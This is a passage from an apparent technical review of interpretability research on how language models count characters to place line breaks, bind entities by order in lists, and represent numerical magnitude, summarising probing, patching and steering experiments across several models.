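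At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both representations are only moderately curved. The residual stream holds the sum of the two vectors. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the sum for 8 remaining characters and a 4-character word would equal the sum for 3 remaining characters and a 9-character word, although only the first word fits. With perpendicular directions, each pair has its own point, and a single flat boundary separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

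Gurnee and colleagues built a classifier from this boundary in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it ranked a place with a line break higher than a place without one 91% of the time. Part of the error arises because the model doesn't always predict the right word.

This is the least complete part of the account. A thorough method would take probability from every word that is too long to fit and give it to the line break, but the model doesn't seem to do this. The researchers found that its predicted distribution at the end of a line was quite different from the one for the same text without line breaks. They also didn't determine how the model handles words made of several tokens, or cases where several words of different lengths are likely.

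### Testing the account

The researchers tested the count subspace by removing it in one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its predictions of other tokens changed little. As a baseline, they removed random subspaces of the same size. They repeated the test on the two-dimensional subspace for the space remaining on the line and got the same result. This selective effect is good evidence that the model needs these subspaces to break lines, since general damage would have affected other tokens too.

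To test whether the subspace controls the behavior, they changed the count in the aluminum passage without changing the text. They took the activation *a*, subtracted the average activation for the true count, and added the average for another count *c*:

a_new = a − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, setting the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called". Changing the count only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter where the model broke lines. Replacing the estimate of remaining space had a similar effect. Because they tested these substitutions on a single passage, the results show that changing the subspace can redirect the prediction, but not how reliably it does so across texts.

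In the third test, Gurnee and colleagues tried to mislead the model by inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage while keeping the line lengths the same. In files that record changes to code, "@@" separates sections, and it can make sense to start counting from it instead of the line break. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@". In the altered passage, these heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break properly.

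They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Without any insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it somewhat but left the line break as the top prediction. A few lowered it a lot, and most of those were code symbols or separators, such as double vertical bars or closing braces. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability more. This is only a correlation, but the original "@@" result is persuasive because the researchers chose the string after seeing what the heads attend to, rather than by searching for inputs that cause errors.

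### The same count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these interventions on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) instead looks for the same character count in open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to predict that count at every layer.

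| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 family (probe on GPT-2) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Model size doesn't explain these differences. Even the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than Pythia 410M. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, especially how much wrapped text it contains, but didn't test this.

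Like Claude, the open models have a smooth curve ordered by count. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech also found dictionary features that peak at different counts across the whole line. But the layer where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude, ranging from layer 3 to layer 18 depending on the model. Three directions held most of the curve's variance, compared with six in Claude.

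Probe scores did not reliably indicate how well a model predicted line breaks. The two small Pythia models had almost the same R², yet one predicted far more breaks than the other. Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.49, although every model T-Tech tested from its family predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks. Using a single width also makes the probes harder to interpret. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, the remaining space is always 150 minus the count, so the probe results can't show which of the two the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using many widths.

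T-Tech only read the count from activations. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses it. They removed the three main directions of the count averages at layer 5 and measured how many characters too early the model predicted a break, allowing for the length of the next word. For lines of 150 characters, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5. Removing three random directions had no effect. This is the same kind of evidence as the ablation in Claude, and it comes from a model that anyone can study. (Todd and colleagues also trained Llama to bring its counts closer to an ideal helix.)

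Two other results from Todd and colleagues complicate the picture of a helix. When they removed three directions that probes had found for an ideal helix, instead of the main directions of the averages, the error hardly changed for widths up to 150 characters. The directions that best fit the ideal shape are therefore not the ones that matter most to the model. Llama's curve also turns once in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the text used to measure it. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions, so 155 characters is probably not a period after which the representation repeats.

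### Counting down in other tasks

Line breaking is one of many tasks in which a model has to stop after a certain length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) first tests another, in which Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has to write a sentence that has a given number of words and ends in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always produced the exact number of words for lengths below 11, and its median error at 24 words was still below four words.

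To find where the model keeps the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with a shorter target into one with a longer target. Patching at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, made the model much more likely to produce the final word early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 but had almost no effect after that, so the target length must reach later tokens by layer 18. Only three heads in that layer had sizable outputs from the "-word" token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards and the third at the very end. Together these "countdown heads", as the researchers call them, produced a signal that grew steadily until just before the target.

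The target length can also be implicit. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) between backticks, followed by the start of a third, and recorded where it predicted the third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings (10 to 24 characters). After this change, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. Closing backticks thus act like line breaks in Claude, which store the width of the preceding line.

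The geometry is similar too. The countdown heads' keys for different target lengths lie on a curve, and their queries for different positions lie on a matching curve. In two of the three heads, a query best matches a key when the position equals the target length, while in the third the match is slightly skewed. The similarities also show ringing. All three heads share one set of keys, so they differ in how their queries transform the current position.

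Dunefsky and colleagues then built probes from the heads' outputs near the end of a sentence and used them to search 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences of equal length, and SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. They also responded near the ends of cells in text tables and in a list of coin tosses. The model has to infer many of these lengths; for example, the news articles contain no indication of where a tweet begins or of its 280-character limit.

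The evidence for this range is weaker than the patching results. The researchers chose interesting examples from those with high probe responses and didn't intervene on the model in these tasks. They also identified the countdown heads by the size of their outputs, not by removing them. The patching shows that the tokens before them carry a target length that the model uses, but the evidence for the three heads' role comes mainly from their activity and geometry.

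A model may also estimate how much it has left to write when no length is given. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in an answer. On grade-school math problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average. Always guessing the median gave an error of 70, and predicting the total length from the prompt and counting down gave 44, so the probe was using information that became available as the answer progressed. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at layer 24 made answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. This shows some control over length, but the estimate is much less precise than a count that can place a line break.

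### A comparison that doesn't need the curve

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B compares numbers differently from the model in the line-breaking study, which rotates one curve against another. When they asked Qwen for the larger of two numbers, the numbers' activations lay on a curve, but patching along one direction for each number was enough to change the answer.

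An attention head copies the first number to the second number's token, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. MLP neurons then compare the numbers over small ranges, and later neurons combine these local results into one answer. Hindupur and colleagues note that their patches show these directions are enough to change the answer, but don't show that the model depends on them.

Qwen brings both numbers to one token, where the MLPs compare them. This resembles the last step of line breaking, in which Claude represents remaining space and word length in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The boundary heads instead make the comparison inside the attention score. Because that score multiplies queries by keys, the quantities must be represented on a curve for it to peak when they match. Qwen's method doesn't have this requirement.

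## How does a model keep track of the order of items it has read?

Suppose a model reads "Ann holds the cup, Bob holds the key, Carl holds the map, Dana holds the pen" and is then asked what Bob holds. To answer "key", it must have linked Bob to the key, which researchers call binding. One way to do this is by order. Bob is the second person, so the answer is the second object. Order here means an item's place in the list, not its token position.

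The causal mask complicates binding because when the text mentions Bob before the key, Bob's activation can't contain the key. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that Bob's activation can still serve as an address that a later token associates with the key. Bob's activation may therefore help the model retrieve the key even if a probe can't find the key there.

### Matching tags

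Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models can attach matching tags to a name and its attribute. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They then replaced the activations of "France" at every layer with those of the first country in an unrelated text. The model now answered that Alice lives in the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob did not change. The replacement activations therefore carried both the country and a tag marking it as part of the first pair, whoever the first person was.

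Rotary encoding acts inside the attention heads, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt next used this to shift the positions of the two names until they had swapped. The model's answers hardly changed, though they would have switched if it matched names to countries by token position. Shifting the countries had a small effect, which favored whichever country came later regardless of the question. The model therefore doesn't rely on token position to match the pairs when it answers. The tags could still have come from token position originally, because the model computed the activations before the shift.

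To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations of the second and first countries over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's exchanges their tags. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs:

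| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. The last row is the most persuasive evidence, because two exchanges that only damaged the activations would not cancel each other out.

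The tags also carry over between tasks. For texts with three pairs, the model's accuracy in the original task was 87% with tags measured on sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", and 88% with the task's own tags. A tag therefore does more than mark words that share a sentence. However, models do not always use tags. In a multiple-choice task, a different model linked each answer's letter directly to its text.

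### A direction for first, second and third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags are ordered, with the second between the first and the third. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They then applied principal component analysis to the model's activations for the box's letter in that last sentence. In middle layers, such as layer 8, the activations lay in list order along one direction of a two-dimensional subspace.

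They then moved the first box's activation along this direction in equal steps. One list contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. With one to six steps, the model's answers for the coffee box were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so two steps can land in the same range and a third can jump over the next one. Averaged over many texts, each object's logit peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place.

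Dai and colleagues also checked that the direction doesn't simply encode token position. They put filler of varying length before the list, which changes the items' token positions but not their order. An activation's coordinate along the direction had a high rank correlation with item order and almost none with the amount of filler. The direction also persisted when the text mentioned objects and boxes near each other without saying which object was in which box, so it primarily encodes order and not the relation between object and box.

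All these edits change activations at the question's tokens. They show that the direction can control which object the model retrieves, but they don't show how the tokens in the list get their order. A later paper on linked items, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), reports that a subspace kept its overall structure when the text was shuffled, and that steering within it still changed the answers.

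### What counts as an item

The three models tested in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) keep track of order by counting facts rather than names, at least in short lists of simple sentences. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", for example, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, whose name and fact have different places in the order, the activation at the end of the prompt was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, and in 96.2% in both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

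Zhou also tested whether the models represent order along the same directions in different texts. Using lists of four facts, he computed the average change in the activation when the question switches from one position in the list to another, such as from the first fact to the second. He then added this change to the activation in new lists with other names and foods. Qwen named the food from the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, while random directions almost never worked. Substituting the activation from a real question about the intended fact worked over 90% of the time in all three models. Llama's activation therefore does determine the answer, but a direction shared between texts seems to capture only part of the information in it.

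### Order against content

Bob's place in the list is not the only thing that can lead a model to the key. It could also look for the item that contains the name "Bob". On ordinary text both methods give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts that separate them. In terms of the example above, the two prompts would be:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
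|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, cup | Bob, key | Carl, map | Dana, pen | What does Dana hold? |
| Source | Bob, cup | Ann, map | Carl, key | Dana, pen | What does Ann hold? |

The researchers copied the last token's activation from the source prompt into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the activation stands for "the second item", the model should now answer "key". If it stands for "the item with Ann", the model should answer "cup". An answer of "map" would mean the activation points directly to the object that was correct in the source prompt, and "pen" would mean copying it had no effect.

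The direct pointer seems useful mainly when the question runs in the other direction and asks who holds the key. The model can't find Bob by looking for "key" in his activation, because the causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the token "key" instead stores a pointer to Bob when the model first reads it. When "key" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and copies it to the last token, where it is used to find Bob.

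A patch that makes the model output "map" could have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer did not occur in the original prompt. When they patched the chosen layer, the model did not give that answer. This is expected if the activation held a pointer, because the original prompt contained nothing for it to point to. The model did give that answer when they patched one layer later, because by then the activation contained the answer itself.

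### The middle of a long list

Earlier studies had mostly used lists of two or three items, for which order explained the answers well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 items in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Order almost completely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last item. For items in the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers were a few places away from the one the patch indicated.

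For items in the middle of the list, content and direct pointers replace order as the main signals. The model relies on the pointer when the answer comes first in its item, as "Bob" does in "Bob holds the key", and mainly on content when the answer comes last. In items with three parts, it uses both to retrieve the middle part. Content has more influence when it indicates an item close to the one order indicates, and less when it indicates an item close to the one the pointer indicates.

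Longer lists also have more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-item list. The results stayed close to those without padding, which means that the number of items matters more than the length of the text. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the order signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item, and content lost influence too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the "lost in the middle" effect, but they tested it only on artificial lists.

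Other work supports the idea that order becomes blurred. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found that a description based on order alone fits Gemma 2 2B well at the start and end of a list but much worse in the middle. In Zhou's lists of up to eight facts, the average activations for neighboring places are closer together later in the list. Steering toward a place succeeded more often when its average activation was farther from its nearest neighbor's (R² = 0.82).

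### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that gives each item *i* a score:

score(i) = w_order · N(i; p, σ²) + w_content · [i = c] + w_pointer · [i = r]

Here *p*, *c* and *r* are the places indicated by order, content and the direct pointer. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so content and the pointer each raise the score of a single item. *N* is a bell curve centered on *p*, so order also raises the scores of nearby items. The curve's width σ depends on *p*, and the fitted curve was widest when *p* was in the middle of the list. The weights for content and the pointer depend on *c* and *r* respectively. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

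They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's average probabilities for some of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *c* and *r* in a 20-item list, and tested it on combinations left out of the fit. Their similarity measure equals 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

| Version of the formula | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three, but order indicates exactly one item | 0.85 |
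| Order alone, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Content and pointer, without order | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Order alone, indicating exactly one item | 0.44 |

The researchers emphasize the gap between 0.95 and 0.44, but it overstates how much content and pointers matter. The version that scores 0.44 puts all the probability on one item, so the measure penalizes it heavily for every near miss. Allowing order to be imprecise removes more than half of the gap. The 0.95 measures how well the formula matches averages over many patched runs, not the share of individual answers it predicts. Fits to a second task and to Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

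The patches make the signals indicate different items, though they indicate the same item when a model reads an ordinary list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made order indicate the same item as either content or the pointer, Gemma consistently selected that item. The mixture of signals can therefore be reliable even where order alone is not.

### Keeping track of beliefs

Order tags can also help a model answer questions about what characters in a story believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They found evidence that Llama 3 70B retrieves the answer in two steps. Each character, object and drink has a tag for its place in the order. The drink's token collects the tags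 of its character and object, and the last token of the prompt collects the tags of the character and object in the question. The model first matches these two sets of tags to bring the drink's order tag to the last token, then uses that tag to fetch the drink itself.

To test this, the researchers took the last token's activation from a story in which Carla came first and her cup contained tea, and patched it into the model as it read another story. After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation held the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch made the model answer "beer", which was the correct answer to neither prompt. The activation at those layers must have represented something like "the first drink", which was beer in the story that received the patch. This result is harder to explain by general disruption than most patching results. All the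 stories had only two characters, so the experiment didn't test the middle of a list, where models track order least reliably.

Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. If Carla can't see Bob, the right answer to a question about what she believes his bottle contains is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations of the sentence about visibility with those from a story in which she can see him. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activations of the question's tokens instead worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did, which suggests that the visibility sentence holds an address and the question holds a matching pointer. The researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the pointer retrieves.

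Possessions can also change owners later in a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies boxes whose contents are exchanged, but only once per text. It also warns that average differences between activations can miss part of a tag if the model doesn't store the tag as a simple sum.

### How training affects the choice

Text-only training seems to favor retrieving items by their order. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the patching test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to its own models on lists of up to eight objects. The model trained only on text retrieved items mainly by order, while those also trained on images matched content, even when the test contained only text.

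Varied training data may lead models to learn tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on texts with two name–attribute pairs. With a vocabulary of five tokens, swapping the tags switched the answer in only 23% of cases, but with larger vocabularies it did so almost every time. A network without attention also developed tags, so they don't depend on the transformer's design.

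Zhou followed the change through the training of a full-sized language model, OLMo-2 7B. After 5 billion tokens, the activations at the end of a question depended on which person the question named. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

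## Does a model store the size of a number?

Probes can read the approximate size of a number from a language model's activations, usually more precisely for small numbers than for large ones. Researchers can make a model's answers larger or smaller by moving its activations along a direction associated with size, but they have had little success setting the answers to a chosen value.

### Size in word embeddings

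In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to predict a number's value from its embedding. They used 80% of the integers from 0 to 999 for training and the rest for testing. With GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector, a linear probe had a typical error of 23. The error was 64 with BERT and 275 with random vectors. GloVe and BERT learned only from text, so the way people use numbers in writing must reveal a good deal about the numbers' size.

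Digits also contain a lot of information about a number's size. A more flexible probe cut GloVe's error to 14, but the same probe had an error of only 10 on the output of an untrained network that read each number character by character. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model learned about size in training.

The probes failed on numbers outside their training range. Wallace and colleagues trained them on integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on integers from −2,000 to 2,000. With BERT, predictions for larger numbers mostly stayed near the highest value seen in training, and with word2vec, predictions fell as the numbers rose. If the embeddings lay evenly spaced along a straight line, a linear probe could predict any number by extending that line. But the failure doesn't show that the embeddings lack the sizes of larger numbers, because training doesn't constrain what a flexible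 probe predicts outside its range.

### Probing the numbers in a sum

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, studied the activations of larger models instead of embeddings. They gave 9,000 addition problems, with numbers of two to ten digits, to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The probes had a high R² at every layer.

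A high R² is less impressive here than it sounds, because each length from two to ten digits was equally common, and a probe that could only count digits would already reach about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions depended mainly on length, but by layer 10 they followed the actual values closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained control probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits. These did worse than the probes for the real numbers, so the activations contain information about more than the length. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true value.

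### Equal differences or equal ratios?

The word "linearly" in that title describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers. A linear probe for the logarithm works best if equal steps along its direction multiply the number by equal factors. Suppose that a number *n* lies at position *n* along one direction, and at log₁₀ *n* along another:

| Step | Distance if position is *n* | Distance if position is log₁₀ *n* |
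|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 910 to 1,000 | 90 | 0.04 |

The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 100 to 109 on an evenly spaced scale, but the same as from 100 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale leaves much less room between large numbers, which would explain why models represent them less precisely. The two scales are hard to distinguish over a short range. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the distance from 100 to 110 is 0.041 and the distance from 110 to 120 is 0.038, so the scale can look evenly spaced in an experiment that covers a narrow range.

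AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values. They had models repeat numbers from several groups, one running from 1 to 20 and the others close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then found each group's average position along the direction of greatest variation, and estimated the factor β by which the gap between neighboring groups grows at each step. β would be 10 if numbers that differ by the same amount were equally far apart, and 1 if numbers with the same ratio were. β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model, with Mistral 7B at 1.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were so poorly ordered along this direction that its β means little.

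Partial least squares (PLS), which does use the values, gave a different result. It looks for directions along which the activations vary together with a chosen target. With the number itself as the target, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.9. Both results can be true because an activation has thousands of dimensions, so one direction can follow *n* while another follows log *n*, and a supervised method tends to find the scale of its target.

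Length may also explain the unsupervised result, because a number's logarithm is roughly proportional to how many digits it has. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random strings of letters of the same lengths as the numbers. In most models the strings were less orderly than the numbers, but in Pythia they gave a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.94 for numbers. The compression in Pythia may therefore have little to do with numerical size.

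Stronger evidence comes from Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, who used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, all but one of which have their own token in Llama 3 8B. Cacioli compared the distance between each pair of activations with the difference between the two numbers and with the difference between their logarithms. At Llama's best layers, the logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and the plain differences 14% to 32%. The logarithms also fit better in every layer tested of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The number of digits had an effect of its own, but a much smaller one. (Cacioli reads Zhu and colleagues' result as evidence for a linear scale and argues that the two findings are compatible, but their probes predicted logarithms too.)

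The scale need not be exactly logarithmic, since any smooth compression would produce similar distances. Cacioli suggests that the compression arises because small numbers are far more common in text, so a model gains most by telling them apart. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of integers fell steadily with size. Testing the explanation would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

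### Size mixed with spelling

Numbers can also resemble each other as strings. The numbers 100 and 200 differ in one digit, while 199 and 200 differ in all three. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The first is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The second is a logarithmic distance, which for positive numbers is

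d(x, y) = 1 − e^(−|log x − log y|)

This equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, and so are 10 and 20.

On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%. Writing the numbers as "int(…)", which marks an integer in many programming languages, reduced the share explained by edit distance to 16%. Writing them as "str(…)", for a string of characters, raised it to 31%. The context therefore changes how much the ratings depend on size relative to spelling, but neither form removed the effect of spelling.

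Marjieh and colleagues used linear probes to read both distances from Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, so it must have learned in training which tokens share digits.

Mixing a number's size with its spelling may lead to wrong decisions. In one prompt, a user needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes at 685 and 791. The second is much closer, but the first shares two digits with the target. On problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. The errors are consistent with the models confusing size with spelling, but the researchers didn't alter either representation to test whether this confusion caused them.

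### When the probe does better than the answer

Questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" show a large gap between what probes can read from models and the answers the models give. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such questions, each with one number in scientific notation. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

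The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The 2.3% error depends on training the probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Mistral therefore doesn't simply convert both notations to one shared scale, although a single direction in its activations predicts the logarithm fairly well for both.

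When the two numbers differed by less than about 15%, these size estimates were too noisy to show which was larger. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe at the end of the question to predict the larger number directly. In four of the seven models, this probe did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the two estimates, which suggests that those models compute the comparison itself. The table gives its accuracy over all pairs, along with the accuracy of the models' own answers before and after fine-tuning:

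| Model | Probe | Answers, one example in the prompt | Answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
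| OLMo-2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1, whose activations aren't public, answered 94.2% correctly.

The gap between the first two columns is large, but the comparison is unfair because the probe was trained on 8,000 solved examples and the model was given only one. Llama 2 chose whichever position, first or second, had held the answer in that example. Adding more examples to the prompt improved every model, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems closed most of the gap. Much of the original failure may therefore have occurred because the models didn't pick up the task from a single example.

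In the last column, the researchers trained the model and the probe together, adding a small multiple of the probe's loss to the usual one:

L = L_answer + 0.02 × L_probe

Adding the probe's loss to training raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, though Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. The paper interprets the gain as a sign that better internal representations cause better answers. But the probe's target is the answer to the question, so the extra loss may help only as a second training signal for the same task. An extra loss for predicting the size of each number did not help.

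Yuchi and colleagues state that probing reveals "representation, not usage", and that they did not intervene on the representations while the models were answering.

Cacioli found a similar gap in Llama and Mistral, which also represented durations and distances on a logarithmic scale but did no better than chance at choosing the longer duration or the greater distance. These questions mixed units, and "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" produced quite different activations, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

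### Pushing a number up or down

Zhu and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B as it added 5678 and 1234. They replaced one digit's activation at layer 8 with the activation from the same place in a prompt that had 9999 instead of 5678. Patching the "6" changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the hundreds digit of 5678 had changed. At that token, a probe can read the number so far, which is 56 in the original prompt and 99 in the other. If the model had added using this running value, the patch should have changed 5678 to 9978 and the answer to 11212. A probe could also read a number's value later in the prompt, but patching the activations there had almost no effect, except at the last token.

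The last token gave better results. Zhu and colleagues took the direction of the probe for the model's answer and added it to the activations in layers 14 to 19. The answer became larger in 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than when they only lengthened the activation. In one case, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. Pushing the other way made answers smaller about as often. However, any larger number counted as a success. When they calculated the push that should produce a particular answer, the model still gave the original one, so the direction has some influence on the size of the answer but can't be used to set it precisely.

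Models also associate numbers with people and places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for facts such as birth years and populations, then used partial least squares to find directions in the activations that predicted its answers. Seven directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. Shuffling the answers before fitting removed the effect.

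They then moved the activations for a name along one direction at a time. The model normally gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As the push along one of these directions grew, the answer became 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. The strongest push the other way lowered the answer only to 1880. Across 100 people left out of the fit, the strength of the push and the year the model gave had a rank correlation of 0.84.

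For the population of Zittau, a German town, the model's answer jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step and later reached 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output numbers common in its training text, such as the population of the world. The jumps are uneven, so the experiment supports an ordered direction but not a regular scale. Birth years would reveal little about the scale, since the steps from 1900 to 1950 and from 1950 to 2000 are equal in years and differ by less than 3% in logarithms.

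These directions also affected other facts. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed stated death years, with a correlation of 0.68, which could be reasonable because people born later usually die later. But across all the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. The directions may therefore partly control a general tendency to give larger or smaller numbers, with the question determining whether the answer is a year or a population.

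The layer where a model represents size most clearly may not be the layer where it uses size to compare numbers. Cacioli pushed Llama 3's activations along a size direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer about four times as much as pushing along random directions did, though only by 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had hardly more effect than random directions. This is weak evidence against a role for the later layers, because the size direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers. Many directions would fit those numbers perfectly, and the model may not use the one tested.

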